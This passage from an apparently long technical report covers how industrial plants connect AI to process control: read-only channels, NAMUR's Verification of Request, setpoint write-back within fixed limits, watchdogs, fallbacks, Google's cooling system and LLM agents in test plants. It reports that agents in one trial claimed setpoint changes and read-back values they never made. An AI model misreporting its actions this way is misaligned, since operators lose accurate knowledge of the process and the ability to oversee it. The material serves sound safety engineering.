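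NAMUR's answer is the NAMUR Open Architecture (NOA), which leaves the pyramid alone and builds a second structure beside it. The concept has three domains:

- Core process control is the existing control system, with its field devices, controllers and operator screens.
- Plant-specific monitoring and optimisation belongs to the plant's owner, who controls what information enters and leaves the core.
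- Central monitoring and optimisation holds newer software, which may run in a cloud and serve many sites.

An AI model would sit in one of the two outer domains and read from the core through the second channel. NAMUR's *WG 2.8 Automation Architectures* lists the concept, NE 175, under July 2020, and recommendations on a common information model and on security gateways under 2021.

The automation company Beckhoff sells a small computer that provides such a channel. Signals from field devices often pass through an isolator, which electrically separates the devices from the control system. Beckhoff's computer reads from an independent second channel of that isolator, using HART, a protocol that carries digital data over a device's ordinary signal wires. It translates the data into a standard form for the outer domains. The company's magazine, PC Control (2023), describes its use at a Bayer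 site in Dormagen, Germany, where it was attractive because engineers could add the channel without changing the existing controls.

HART can carry commands that change a device's settings, so a read-only design needs something in the channel to block them. This can be a software permission, which someone could change by mistake or on purpose, or a one-way hardware gateway, which is much harder to undo. A plant that relies on the read-only argument should know which one it has.

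### Asking for a change

An AI in the outer domains may find a better way to run the plant, but NE 175 gives it no way to send the result back. *NOA Verification of Request* (2018), a conference paper on returning the results of cloud services to the plant, proposed a way round this before NAMUR had published the architecture. The idea became NE 178 on 10 March 2025. Under Verification of Request (VoR), the outside system describes a proposed change, and servers on the plant's side decide whether to make it.

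Pakala and Diedrich built a demonstration based on a draft of NE 178. A pump fills a water tank through one valve, and the tank drains through another. A controller reads the water level and switches the valves to keep it between a minimum and a maximum. Outside programs can read the level and the valve positions but can't write to either valve.

An outside program, the request issuer, receives notice that the water supply must be shut off. It creates a request with a description, priority, expected impact and time, then sends it to a VoR server. A second server, labelled VAS, handles the plant's own variables and never communicates directly with the issuer.

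| Step | What the plant's side does | At the water tank |
|---|---|---|
| Authentication and authorisation | Checks who sent the request and whether that sender has access | Each program has a certificate, which it exchanges for an access token; the servers reject messages without one |
| Verification | Tests the request against rules that the plant's owner has written | The server checks that this issuer may make this request; the only two types are to open or to close the inlet valve |
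| Mapping | Translates the request into particular equipment and variables | "Close the valve that regulates the water flow" becomes valve 0041, then the address of its switch |
| Acceptance | Checks that the plant is in a suitable state and ready for the change | The job needs no staff on site, so the server accepts it |
| Mapping verification | Checks that the change is still needed and possible | The server reads the level and refuses if the water is below the midpoint between minimum and maximum |
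| Feedback | Tells the issuer what happened | The issuer receives the result "implemented" |

If the minimum were 20 litres and the maximum 80, the server would close the supply at 60 litres and refuse to do so at 45. The outside program doesn't need to know this rule, or even the valve's number. Valve World Expo, a trade fair, lists the same sequence of steps in the published NE 178, and adds that the feedback shouldn't reveal internal information about the plant. A failed login gets no feedback, which gives an intruder less to learn from. The servers timestamp and store every request and reply, so investigators can trace a change to its source.

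If an AI requests several changes together and the plant cannot make all of them, it makes none. For example, an AI might ask for a lower feed and a higher temperature at the reactor. If the plant raised the temperature without lowering the feed, the reactor could produce more heat than the cooling can remove.

The demonstration shows that the messages can pass through the steps in the right order, but it is weaker evidence about control. Pakala and Diedrich assume that the valves carry out every command perfectly, and a tank of water tolerates mistakes. Their published rules also leave a conflict between the request and the tank's controller. After accepting the request, the server closes both valves so that the water stays in the tank. But if the level is one unit below the maximum, the controller's rule opens the outlet at the next reading. The tank would then drain to just above the minimum,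 where the controller would reopen the inlet that the request had closed. Checking each request is therefore not enough when two systems can move the same valve. Engineers would also have to stop the controller from overriding the accepted request, or switch the controller to a different mode first.

Suppliers took some time to turn the idea into products. Yokogawa's undated article *Verification of Request* compares the procedure to a guard that admits only registered apps and values within a set range. When Yokogawa wrote it, nobody yet sold a complete system that included the path back into the control system.

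### How a request becomes a write

According to Pakala and Diedrich, NAMUR calls in NE 178 for efforts to automate the acceptance step, in which the plant agrees to a change, and to keep people out of it. In their example of a refusal, the staff needed to watch the change are absent, which a computer could check from a shift roster.

With automated acceptance, an AI's request can change the plant without a person entering the change, so the system is closed loop by the definition used here, even though the AI has no write access of its own. Suppose the reactor is running steadily with no alarms, and its AI requests a setpoint of 151 °C. The VoR server verifies the sender and checks the request against the authority table, which allows steps of 1 °C. At a feed of 9 t/h, the new setpoint requires removing 459 kW of heat. This is below the table's limit of 480 kW, so the controller receives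 the setpoint. At 10 t/h, it would require removing 510 kW, so the server would reject the request.

VoR therefore bridges the read-only view and write-back. A plant can begin with an operator approving every request, then automate acceptance one kind of request at a time, starting with the easiest to reverse. The AI needs no new permissions, and the plant can return to manual approval by changing one rule.

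A person who compares the request with what is happening on site can notice things that nobody wrote into the rules, such as a contractor working near the tank, but an automated check can't. VoR also needs a route for requests to enter, so the plant gives up part of the security advantage of one-way transfer. This route is much narrower than general write access, because an attacker who took over the AI could send only the kinds of request that the rules allow. But the VoR server needs strong protection of its own, because an attacker who controlled it could rewrite the rules.

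### Objections to read-only AI

The most practical objection is that entering advice by hand takes a lot of work, as operators at Google's data centres complained. The reactor's AI can calculate a new setpoint every five minutes, or 96 times in an eight-hour shift. If an operator needs 30 seconds to read, consider and enter each one, the work takes 48 minutes per shift, and ten such reactors would take up the entire shift.

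Supporters of read-only AI can reply that few of those changes matter. If the developers had the AI recommend only changes of at least 1 °C, the operator might enter five in a shift. Manual entry works well for slow decisions, such as a daily production target or the date of a repair, but badly where the benefit comes from many small corrections, because waiting an hour for an operator to enter them can lose most of the gain.

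A button that enters the recommended value would save the typing, but it needs a working write path. It also strengthens a second objection, that approval can become routine. An operator who has accepted 500 good recommendations may hardly look at the next one. Typing the number at least gives the operator time to doubt it, so making approval easier tends to weaken it as a check.

The better reply is to ask for approval only where a person's judgement adds something. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend this for IT agents, with human approval where a mistake would do serious damage or be hard to reverse. For a reactor, that might mean requiring approval for every change of feed but not for a half-degree change in temperature. But then a person no longer decides on every change, and the plant ends up fairly close to automated acceptance.

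The third objection is that bad advice can do harm without any write access. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that false information from an AI can lead decision makers into unsafe operating conditions or damage to equipment. An AI that gives no warning can be just as harmful, because operators who rely on it may miss the same danger. They may also lose the manual skills they need when the AI fails. The agencies suggest training staff to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as vibration readings or their own senses, and having the AI give its reasons. They add that it is an open question whether current methods of explaining AI decisions are good enough for OT.

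This also weakens the claim about responsibility. Operators remain formally answerable for a setpoint they entered, but that accountability is of limited value if they had no practical way to judge the setpoint. They can easily check a recommendation to lower the feed because the cooling water is warm, but when a recommendation rests on a pattern in 200 measurements, they can only trust it or ignore it.

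Bad advice may also go through fewer checks than a bad request. If the AI sends a VoR server a request for 152 °C at a feed of 10 t/h, the server calculates 520 kW and refuses. If the AI instead shows 152 °C to an operator who types it in, the controller may check only that the value is within the accepted range of setpoints, which it is. A plant that keeps its AI read-only should therefore apply the heat condition to every new setpoint, whoever enters it.

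## The case for letting an AI write within fixed limits

Once a plant checks every new setpoint against the same rules, an operator who only types in the AI's number adds less protection than before. The AI could instead write the number itself, provided that the control system enforces limits the AI can't change and the ordinary controllers keep running the process if the AI stops. Supporters of this approach can point out that plants have worked this way for more than sixty years, using computers that weren't called AI.

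### Computers that write setpoints

In 1959 Texaco and the computer maker Ramo-Wooldridge used an RW-300 computer to control a polymerisation process at Texaco's refinery in Port Arthur, Texas. Engineers often call this the first closed-loop control of an industrial process by a digital computer. According to the Computer History Museum's *Texaco refinery, Port Arthur, Texas*, the computer made the process more efficient and reduced the cost of replacing catalyst.

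The RW-300 computer worked through the plant's conventional pneumatic controllers, which run on air pressure, rather than replacing them. Phister (1959) explained the design in *How To Plan Computer Control*, writing for the company that sold the machine. The computer read the instruments, solved equations describing the process and adjusted the controllers' setpoints, which it might do every two minutes or only once an hour. The controllers handled the rapid disturbances in between and could carry on if the computer failed.

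Phister also answered an early version of the read-only argument, which held that a computer with no connection to the process could print guides for the operators to follow. Raw materials, the weather and the condition of the equipment changed several times a day, sometimes every minute, and the best setpoints changed with them. A printed guide to every combination would be too cumbersome to use, since five such variables with ten possible values each would need 100,000 rows.

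Model predictive control (MPC) is the modern descendant of this arrangement. Shell's engineers first applied their version in 1973 (Qin and Badgwell, 2003, *A survey of industrial model predictive control technology*). At each step, MPC predicts how the plant will respond, works out a series of moves that brings it towards the target within the limits, and sends only the first move. It then reads the new measurements and calculates again, so it can correct a poor prediction. In a typical plant, one optimiser sets targets for the whole site every day and another refines them for each unit every hour. MPC acts every minute, and the PID loops below it act every second.

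The profit comes mainly from running closer to a limit. Suppose the invented reactor makes more product when hotter but must stay below 155 °C. If its temperature swings by 5 °C, the highest usable setpoint is 150 °C. If better control cuts the swings to 2 °C, the setpoint can rise to 153 °C. Rawlings's *MPC* reproduces Qin and Badgwell's count of 4,542 industrial applications, 1,985 of them in oil refining.

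Some of these products already contained neural networks, which become unreliable outside the range of their training data. Aspen Target calculated a confidence index while it ran, and when the index fell, it gradually switched from the neural network to a simpler linear model. The argument for AI is therefore the fairly modest one that a better learned model replaces the old one while everything beneath it stays the same.

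The MPC precedent is weaker for an AI trained on records of steady running, because such an AI may have seen few deliberate changes to the plant's inputs. Before installing MPC, engineers usually move each input 8 to 15 times to see how the process responds, in tests that can take 5 to 15 days. The history of MPC is still good evidence for letting an AI write within fixed limits, but each new AI has to be shown to work.

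### The write interface

An AI that runs outside the control system needs an interface that controls when it can connect and which of its commands take effect. At the reactor, the control system first checks that the temperature controller is in automatic mode with a remote setpoint, the reactor is running steadily, no alarm is active and the fallback is ready. ABB's *800xA APC* describes an MPC product that detects when a PID loop has left this mode or its valve has reached its limit. When a valve is at its limit, MPC products generally let the setpoint move in only one direction. If the reactor's cooling valve is fully open, for example, the AI may lower the setpoint but not raise it.

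Once these conditions are met, an operator can connect the AI by turning on an enable switch that the AI cannot access. Any fallback turns the switch off, so an AI that crashes and restarts stays disconnected until an operator turns the switch back on.

With each setpoint, the AI sends the time of the oldest measurement it used. The control system might refuse any setpoint based on data more than a minute old, which would stop an AI that was still working from an hour-old feed reading. The control system also checks whether the measurements are valid. Qin and Badgwell found that each measurement in an MPC system carries a status showing whether the sensor is working. Two leading products shut down immediately if a critical measurement failed, but replaced a less important one with the model's prediction.

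These checks generally missed a sensor that drifted within its normal range. If the reactor's feed meter reads 9 t/h when the true feed is 10 t/h, a setpoint of 152 °C appears to need 468 kW of cooling but actually needs 520 kW. The reading is recent and the meter shows no fault. Catching this error requires a second meter or a comparison with another measurement, such as the level in the tank that supplies the feed.

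The next limits apply to the command itself, such as the authority table's range of 145 to 153 °C. Deriving these numbers is harder than enforcing them. The minimum matters as well as the maximum, because unreacted material can build up in a reactor that runs too cold and then react all at once when the reactor warms. Every MPC product in Qin and Badgwell's survey allowed hard minimum, maximum and rate limits. For an outside AI, these limits belong in the control system.

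Engineers also have to decide how the control system handles a command outside the limits. If the limit is 153 °C and the AI sends a setpoint of 158 °C, its calculation is probably wrong, so it is safer to refuse the command, keep the old setpoint and alert the operator. Reducing the setpoint to 153 °C would apply a value that the AI never calculated. After several refusals in a row, the control system can disconnect the AI.

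Once a setpoint has passed, the control system writes it and reads it back to confirm the change. Meanwhile a watchdog, a timer in the control system, checks that the AI is still running. The AI might send a number that increases every ten seconds. Each new number resets the timer, and if 60 seconds pass without one, the fallback begins. The number should come from the part of the program that calculates setpoints, because otherwise a small background task could keep counting after the calculation had frozen. Even then, a watchdog can detect only that the AI has stopped, not that it is sending bad setpoints on time.

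Emerson says that traditional model predictive control (MPC), which is layered above the control system, needs watchdogs and rules for disengaging, while MPC built into the plant's own controllers does not. An AI on a separate server resembles the layered kind, and an AI in a distant data centre has more connections that can fail.

The last part of the interface is bumpless transfer, which prevents a sudden jump when the AI connects or disconnects. When the AI connects, its first setpoint should equal the one already in use. When it disconnects, the controller should move gradually to any new setpoint. Dropping from 153 to 150 °C in one step could open the cooling valve sharply, whereas moving by half a degree a minute takes six minutes and disturbs the process less. Engineers need to test the transfer separately from normal control. In a power-station project by EPRI, an American electricity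 research institute, MPC controlled steam temperature satisfactorily on a simulator before engineers had verified that it could take over smoothly.

### Choosing a fallback

Suppose the AI has raised the reactor's setpoint to 153 °C at a feed of 9 t/h and then crashes. The watchdog detects the crash within a minute. The plant needs a fallback, and engineers have four main choices.

| Fallback | What happens at the reactor | Main weakness |
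|---|---|---|
| Hold the last value | The setpoint stays at 153 °C | The value may become unsafe as conditions change |
| Return to a stored setpoint | The setpoint moves gradually to 150 °C | Someone has to keep the stored value up to date |
| Hand over to conventional control | An ordinary program chooses the setpoint from the current feed, for example 150 °C at 9 t/h and 148 °C at 10 t/h | The program may have errors that nobody noticed while the AI was in charge |
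| Go to a safe state | The feed stops and the cooling valve opens fully | The plant loses production and has to start up again, which carries its own risks |

Phister recommended holding the controllers' setpoints when the computer suddenly disconnected, because this disturbed the process least. The operator then took over. Holding them is still sensible for a short interruption in steady running. At 9 t/h, a setpoint of 153 °C needs 477 kW of cooling, and the reactor can run under these conditions for hours.

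Holding the last setpoint becomes dangerous when the conditions that justified it change. If an operator raises the feed to 10 t/h an hour later, the same setpoint needs 530 kW, which is 20 kW more than the cooling system can remove. The AI can no longer lower the setpoint, and the heat condition does not help if the control system checks it only when a new setpoint arrives. The stored setpoint of 150 °C would need 500 kW, just within the cooling system's capacity.

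If the AI failed because it was reading a broken sensor, holding its last command preserves the error. Even a command that was right halfway through heating a batch is probably wrong ten minutes later. Tanks that fill and empty need particular care. If a held command lets in 10 tonnes an hour while 9.5 tonnes an hour flow out, a tank with room for 2 more tonnes overflows after four hours, even though neither flow has changed.

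Handing over to conventional control is usually best where a working program exists, because that program keeps responding to the plant. Moving the process to a safe state is the last resort, for when nothing else can control it or it has already left its limits. Repeated shutdowns would also conflict with HSE's requirement that control failures should not trigger the protective layers more often than the designers expected.

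Plants can also end up with a fallback that nobody chose. The trade magazine Control Global describes a default setting that switches PID loops to manual when a measurement passes the top or bottom of its scale. Replacing a 1999 instrument with a 2024 model can introduce this behaviour. If it happened at the reactor, the valve would stay where it was, even though the fallback was designed assuming the PID loop would keep working. Engineers should test the fallback again after replacing an instrument, even if the AI hasn't changed.

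### Google's data centres

The best-known example of this arrangement with a learned model is the cooling of Google's data centres, where the model at first only gave advice. *DeepMind AI reduces energy used for cooling Google data centers by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes neural networks trained on records from thousands of sensors. One group of networks predicted how efficiently the site would use energy. Two other groups predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, to check that a recommendation would not break an operating limit. In a test at a working data centre, staff turned the recommendations on and off, and Google reported that cooling used 40 percent less energy while they were on.

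The operators found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, and they asked whether the AI could carry them out itself. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that by August 2018 it was doing so at several data centres. Every five minutes, a system in the cloud read the sensors and predicted the effects of different combinations of actions. It chose the combination that would use the least energy within its safety limits and sent the commands to the site, where the local control system checked them against its own limits before applying them.

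Google listed eight safeguards, most of which have a counterpart in the reactor's interface.

| Google's safeguard | Counterpart at the reactor |
|---|---|
| Continuous monitoring for broken safety limits | The control system checks temperature and heat load between writes |
| Automatic switch to a neutral state if the AI breaks a limit | The setpoint returns to 150 °C |
| Smooth transfer during the switch | The setpoint moves by half a degree a minute |
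| Two checks on every action, in the cloud and on site | The AI and the control system each apply the limits |
| Constant communication between the cloud and the site | The watchdog expects a new number every ten seconds |
| Uncertainty estimates, with low-confidence actions discarded | The AI sends no setpoint when its forecast is unreliable |
| Ordinary rules as a backup | A conventional program chooses the setpoint |
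| Human override at any time | The operator turns off the enable switch |

At launch, the system used 12 percent less energy for each unit of cooling than the site's historical baseline. Nine months later it used around 30 percent less, an improvement Gamble and Gao credit to the growing amount of training data. One operator was surprised that the AI had learned to use winter weather to produce colder water than normal, which reduced the energy needed for cooling. Google had kept the limits narrower than necessary, giving up some savings for safety, and planned to widen them as the technology matured.

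Google reported these figures itself, and the 40 and 30 percent measure different things, so they do not show that direct control saved less than advice. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that other researchers criticised the 2016 result as impossible to reproduce. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that reported savings are not always comparable and may be a poor guide to what another site could achieve. The case is more useful as evidence that the interface worked in daily operation, although a data centre has no reaction that can run away.

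Google's system also fits the MPC precedent, since Gamble and Gao describe it as predicting the results of possible actions and then choosing among them. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count it as reinforcement learning without a public primary source, though people often describe it that way. The survey does count a later project with Trane Technologies, which tested a reinforcement learning controller on the cooling of two commercial buildings. That controller kept a margin for errors in its predictions and handed over to the existing rules if it found no safe action.

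Progress since then has been uneven. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* cites savings of 14 to 21 percent from reinforcement learning in a production data centre in 2025. But *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) describes such control in large working data centres as still at an early stage. Meta trains its controller in a simulator because learning on the real equipment could cause unsafe temperatures, according to its paper *simulator based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024).

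Jim Gao, who co-wrote both of Google's accounts, later co-founded Phaidra, which sells AI control, according to its *breakthrough AI driven liquid cooling management*. Phaidra's design is similar to Google's. Its *Virtual plant operator technology* (2024) lists checks for old data, permitted setpoint ranges, a regular signal that reveals a lost connection, and an automatic return to local control. The company starts with tight limits and loosens them as operators gain confidence. It says much of the saving comes from making the same decisions as a good operator, but at the right moment and more consistently. If so, many of the gains don't require unusual commands, and narrow limits may sacrifice less of the saving than they seem to.

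Research on learned controllers gives another reason to enforce the limits outside the AI. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) compares two ways of keeping a controller within temperature limits. The first builds the limits into the score the controller learns to maximise. The second trains the controller to imitate existing operation, then corrects its actions before they take effect. The second method broke the limits far less often and still saved substantial power.

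### A language model in a dry room

All of these systems predict numbers or learn control actions. In *Narrow and Deep*, Joo and Kim (2026) gave the same kind of restricted access to agents built on large language models. Their test plant, at the Korea Institute of Energy Research, supplies very dry air of the kind some factories need. The plant is experimental but uses commercial equipment, and several research groups use it daily.

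The agents could write to the plant through only one path. For each command, a fixed program checked in order:

1. whether the agent was allowed to change that setpoint in the current run;
2. whether the value was within the permitted range;
3. whether a person had written to the plant recently;
4. whether the change respected absolute limits, a maximum step, hourly and cumulative limits, and a waiting time between changes.

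If the command passed, the program wrote the value, read it back and recorded it. It also recorded every refusal. The third check protects human override by preventing the agent from immediately undoing an operator's change.

In each run, the agent could change only one setpoint. Joo and Kim told it the goal but not which setpoint it could change or what the limits were, so it had to learn these from refusals. In eight runs, the goal was to raise the dew point of the air leaving the test chamber to between −24 and −21 °C. In the other six, it was to warm the chamber by 0.6 °C, with anything from 0.3 to 0.9 °C counting as success. The second task was slow because a 1 °C change in the supply air warmed the chamber by only 0.15 to 0.2 °C, and most of that effect took about three hours to appear.

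The agents succeeded in 12 of the 14 runs. All eight dew-point runs reached the target within 21 minutes of the first accepted command, and four of the six temperature runs did so in about an hour. Every setpoint change went through the safety program.

The program refused 25 of the 61 commands that reached it. Fifteen named a setpoint that the run did not allow, nine exceeded the cumulative limit and one was too large a step. Joo and Kim ended one run after the agent had received five refusals in a row. Because they had hidden the permitted setpoint from the agents, the high refusal rate is weak evidence of how often a fully informed agent would break its limits. They also made no run without the safety program, so nobody knows what the refused commands would have done. No person wrote to the plant during a run, so the check for recent human writes never had to stop a command.

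Eleven of the refused commands were for the chilled-water setpoint. The agents could consult the plant's operating knowledge, which recommends adjusting this setpoint together with the supply-air setpoint. A skilled operator might well have made the same change. Fixed limits can therefore block good commands as well as bad ones, especially when a good solution requires changing two setpoints together.

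The agents' own reports were less reliable than their control. In at least four runs, they reported setpoint changes they had not made. One agent sent no command for 3 hours and 10 minutes while reporting five changes, four of them with values it claimed to have read back from the plant. An operator who relied on these messages would have been misled about the process. Joo and Kim conclude that the safety program's log should be the official record, which is a good rule for any AI that can write commands.

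Better information helped the agents but did not remove the need for checks. In a separate test on nine tasks from the plant's records, Joo and Kim gave four language models a written description of the equipment, its automatic logic and past problems. The share of trials in which a model made the most tempting misjudgement fell from about 40 to 20 percent.

### Writing outputs

Much of this case depends on the AI writing setpoints and leaving separate controllers to operate the valves. Engineers considered the alternative, direct digital control, in the 1960s. *Direct digital control at the threshold* (Kloch and Schoeffler, 1964) describes a central computer that replaces those controllers and operates the valves itself. An AI that wrote the reactor's valve position this way every five minutes would leave disturbances uncorrected until its next write.

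A crash also becomes urgent. Suppose the AI has set the cooling valve to remove 450 kW, which is right for 150 °C at a feed of 9 t/h. The AI then crashes, and the feed rises to 10 t/h, which needs 500 kW of cooling, but the valve doesn't move. If the tank holds 2 tonnes of liquid with the heat capacity of water, and the cooling stays at 450 kW, the temperature reaches the alarm at 160 °C in about 15 minutes and the trip at 170 °C about 7 minutes later. If the AI wrote setpoints instead, the PID controller would have opened the valve further as soon as the temperature began to rise.

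Limits on outputs such as valve position also protect less than limits on setpoints. A maximum setpoint of 153 °C restricts the temperature the controller aims for, but a valve range of 20 to 80 percent sets no temperature limit. An opening of 40 percent might be ample at a low feed rate and far too little at a high one. To make output limits meaningful, engineers have to link them to the state of the plant and recheck them every few seconds.

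The fallback then has to be a conventional controller ready to take over at any moment. While the AI operates the valve, this controller has to track the valve's actual position. Otherwise its integral term keeps accumulating an error it can't correct, and it might move the valve from, say, 43 to 70 percent when it takes over. An example from the engineering software company MathWorks applies the same idea to model predictive control (MPC) by giving the idle controller the control signal actually in use.

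Output control is still possible. An AI has controlled a chemical process at ENEOS Materials in Japan, and some MPC runs inside the plant's controllers every second. But a plant that lets an AI write outputs loses the working controller between the computer and the valve, which is the feature that made the Port Arthur design attractive. Giving that up should require much stronger evidence, and a slow AI that gains nothing from moving valves directly should write setpoints instead.

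### Harm inside the limits

An AI can obey every limit and still run the plant badly. If it holds the reactor at 153 °C when 150 °C would make the same product, the cooling system must continuously remove an extra 27 kW. No alarm sounds, because every temperature and command is within limits.

An AI can also wear out equipment while staying within its limits. Suppose it switches the setpoint between 150 and 151 °C every five minutes. Each step is within the 1 °C limit, and the setpoint never ends an hour more than 1 °C from where it began, but the controller has to adjust the cooling valve 288 times a day. Sticking valves and coarse measurements can start similar cycles without any AI, and Control Global's *Model Predictive Control* raises the problem of stopping MPC from responding to them.

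Conflict with another controller can be harder to see. The dry-room plant cools air with chilled water and can warm it again with four electric heaters. If an AI made the water colder than necessary, the heaters could have to work harder, but the air would still leave the unit at the right temperature. Each controller would be working correctly while the plant used extra energy to cool and reheat the same air.

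Supporters of write-back can reply that conventional control has all these faults too and that engineers know how to manage them. MPC usually penalizes large or frequent moves. The hourly limit can count total movement, so the AI in the valve example would use up its 3 °C after three changes and have to wait. Operators can also compare energy use with the AI on and off, as Google did in 2016, and withdraw permission if the savings disappear. Most of these harms build up over days or weeks, which leaves time to find them.

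This reply works best for waste. Wear can eventually become a safety problem, because a cooling valve that moves too often may stick when cooling is most urgent. Conflicts between controllers are also easy to miss if each system has its own display and team. A plant should therefore measure valve movements and total energy use from the first day of write-back, and its comparison should include every other controller that affects the same equipment.

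## The case for AI agents that handle upsets and run whole units

The reactor's authority table lets the AI write setpoints only during steady running with no active alarm. When something breaks, the AI disconnects and the operator takes over. Supporters of AI agents would reverse this arrangement. They argue that conventional controllers already handle steady running well, and that people need the most help during an upset, when a fault or disturbance pushes the process out of normal operation.

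### When the controls run out

Suppose deposits in the reactor's cooling jacket reduce its capacity from 510 to 420 kW. At 150 °C and the normal feed of 9 t/h, the reactor needs 450 kW of cooling. The controller opens the cooling valve fully, but this isn't enough. Lowering the setpoint can't help, so someone has to cut the feed.

The longer the feed cut is delayed, the larger it has to be. At 150 °C, a feed of 8 t/h needs only 400 kW, and the temperature starts to fall. If nobody acts, a tank holding 2 tonnes of liquid reaches the alarm at 160 °C after about 21 minutes. The operator then has about nine minutes before the trip at 170 °C, and must cut the feed below 7 t/h.

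An experienced operator might notice the fully open valve and cut the feed long before the alarm, but a newer one may never have seen a fouled jacket. Vyas and Mercangöz point out in *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (2025) that operators get little practice with rare faults and then face them under time pressure, often in a flood of alarms. They also cite an estimate that retirements and labour shortages could leave over 2.1 million US manufacturing jobs unfilled by 2030. According to Lichtenberg's *Honeywell Technologies CEO says 50 years of automation have gotten too complex* (2026), the company's CEO sees the same problem in refineries, hospitals and data centres, where people can no longer keep up with the exceptions.

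An LLM-based agent could read trends, alarms and written procedures together, and suggest a smaller feed while 8 t/h was still enough. The more ambitious claim is that an agent able to handle upsets could also take a unit through start-up, load changes and shutdown, so one operator could oversee several units.

### The trial at Ruwais

The petrochemical company Borouge has tried this at its plastics complex in Ruwais, United Arab Emirates. Honeywell (2025) announced the project in June 2025 as the industry's first "AI-driven control room". Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Borouge advances AI operations at Ruwais facility* (2026) reports that by January 2026 the two companies had completed a proof of concept in live production, building on trials in 2025.

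The widely quoted gains from this trial are projections. Borouge said the results indicated the potential to raise efficiency by up to 20 percent, cut downtime by 20 percent and lower operating costs by up to 15 percent. It gave no measured improvement and no baseline. In the January announcement, Borouge also did not say which unit the AI worked on, for how long or how many upsets occurred. Nor did it say whether the AI wrote any commands, and an AI that only advises operators can also run in a live production environment.

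Honeywell (2026) introduced the product that followed, Experion Cognition, in June. The company says its agents "proactively act on behalf of the operator" to help resolve abnormal situations, so that less experienced staff can run a plant with the knowledge of a veteran. chemXplore's *Honeywell launches Experion Cognition for autonomous control rooms at Borouge Ruwais* reports that sales are planned to start in the third quarter and that, in several pilots, the software predicted alarm incidents an average of 5 to 10 minutes before the alarms. At the reactor, that would give the operator 14 to 19 minutes before the trip instead of nine. The value of such warnings also depends on how many are false, which chemXplore does not report.

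Predicting an alarm only requires reading data. Indian Chemical News writes that the product can also recommend corrective actions "or in some cases execute" them, which suggests that a plant can give it write access. This is not evidence that the agents used such access at Ruwais.

In October, Honeywell launched another industrial AI platform, according to dpa-AFX's *Honeywell Launches Forge Plant Cognition* (2026). A week later, Nofal's Arabic-language *AI Cuts the Cost of a Barrel by 29 Cents* (2026) reported Honeywell's preliminary estimate that a new AI platform could be worth over $60 million a year to a refinery at full capacity. Lichtenberg's *Honeywell Technologies launches a 'brain behind the building' with Nvidia and Dell* (2026) reports that a related product for buildings was tested at Nvidia's headquarters, and that Honeywell's technology chief said people would run it for now.

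### Propose, validate, execute

Researchers have published far more detail about agents in simulated plants. Most of their designs separate the agent's proposal from the decision to carry it out. In *From Detection to Action*, Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) divide an operator's work among several programs and use an LLM mainly to plan and choose actions. With the fouled cooling jacket, the sequence might run as follows.

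1. **Read the plant state.** Ordinary monitoring software finds that the cooling valve is fully open and the temperature is still rising.
2. **Retrieve what the plant knows.** The agent queries a knowledge graph, a database that links equipment, limits, faults and procedures. It learns that the heat load depends on the feed as well as the temperature.
3. **Draft a plan.** The LLM proposes lowering the temperature setpoint to 147 °C.
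4. **Check it.** A digital twin simulates the plan, and fixed rules compare the result with the plant's limits. The simulated temperature keeps rising, so the rules reject the plan and return the reason, which is that the valve can't open any further.
5. **Draft again.** The LLM proposes cutting the feed to 8 t/h. The simulated temperature falls and the plan passes.
6. **Act.** The control system applies the new feed setpoint, and the ordinary controllers move the valves.
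7. **Fall back.** If no plan passes within a set time or number of attempts, a safety system takes over without the agent.

The reactor's authority table would have to change, because it lets the agent only advise on the feed rate. A cautious revision might let the agent cut the feed during an upset but never raise it.

Vyas, Gill and colleagues tested the method on a simulated reactor with three faults, running each fault ten times with each of two small OpenAI models. GPT-4.1-mini produced an acceptable plan in 28 of 30 runs, averaging 52 seconds per run, and GPT-4o-mini did so in 23, averaging 43 seconds. Runs that ended in the fallback counted as failures. The models differed most when the cooling valve stuck nearly closed. GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in all ten of those runs, often after a rejection, while GPT-4o-mini succeeded in four and never found an acceptable plan in the other six,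 even after feedback on what was wrong.

According to the same paper, a digital twin can test a plan only against faults that someone has modelled. This weakens the case for agents, because unexpected faults are the main reason for wanting one. If an unknown side reaction were overheating the reactor, a twin based on a fouled jacket could show a feed of 8 t/h as safe when it was still too high.

### Setpoints and equipment states

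An agent can respond to an upset by changing a setpoint to cut the feed, or by changing the state of equipment, such as starting a standby cooling-water pump. The fault-recovery tutorial by Vyas and colleagues treats these as separate problems because they go wrong in different ways and need different checks.

Equipment choices are finite because a pump is either on or off and a plant has a limited number of operating states. Simple rules can check almost instantly whether a pump exists, is available and belongs to the chosen route, so the agent can have many attempts. Setpoints vary continuously, and rules alone can't show whether the plant will reach a permitted value. Checking this requires a simulation, which is slower, so the agent gets fewer attempts.

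Many recoveries need both kinds of change. The agent might start the standby pump and then choose a temperature setpoint that suits the cooling the pump provides. The software has to keep track of these stages, or it may attribute the effects of a bad setpoint to the pump and reverse the good decision to start it.

*From Detection to Action* also gives examples of models choosing the wrong equipment in a simulated plant that mixes liquids in tanks. GPT-4.1-mini handled all 50 runs with a fault, and GPT-4o-mini handled 41. When the main pump was degraded, GPT-4o-mini correctly chose the bypass pump but sometimes started the main pump as well. When only a sensor had failed, it sometimes sent the liquid through the bypass although the main route still worked. It never left out a pump or valve that its plan required. A rule that allowed only the equipment on the chosen route would have caught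 the extra pump but not the unnecessary bypass.

The tutorial advises against using an agent where fixed rules already cover the problem, where only a few faults are possible or where the plant must react within milliseconds. It is hard to judge in advance whether fixed rules cover the problem.

### Reasoning or a short list of actions

An agent may stabilise a plant because engineers gave it a few well-chosen actions, almost any of which might work, rather than because it reasons well. *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management* (Alhazmi, 2026) compared LLMs with a simple program that had the same information, actions and checks.

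The test plant was the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that control researchers have used since 1993. It is unstable without control, and because it recycles material, a change in one vessel can disturb the others for hours. The plant shuts down if the reactor's temperature or pressure gets too high, or if a vessel gets too full or too empty.

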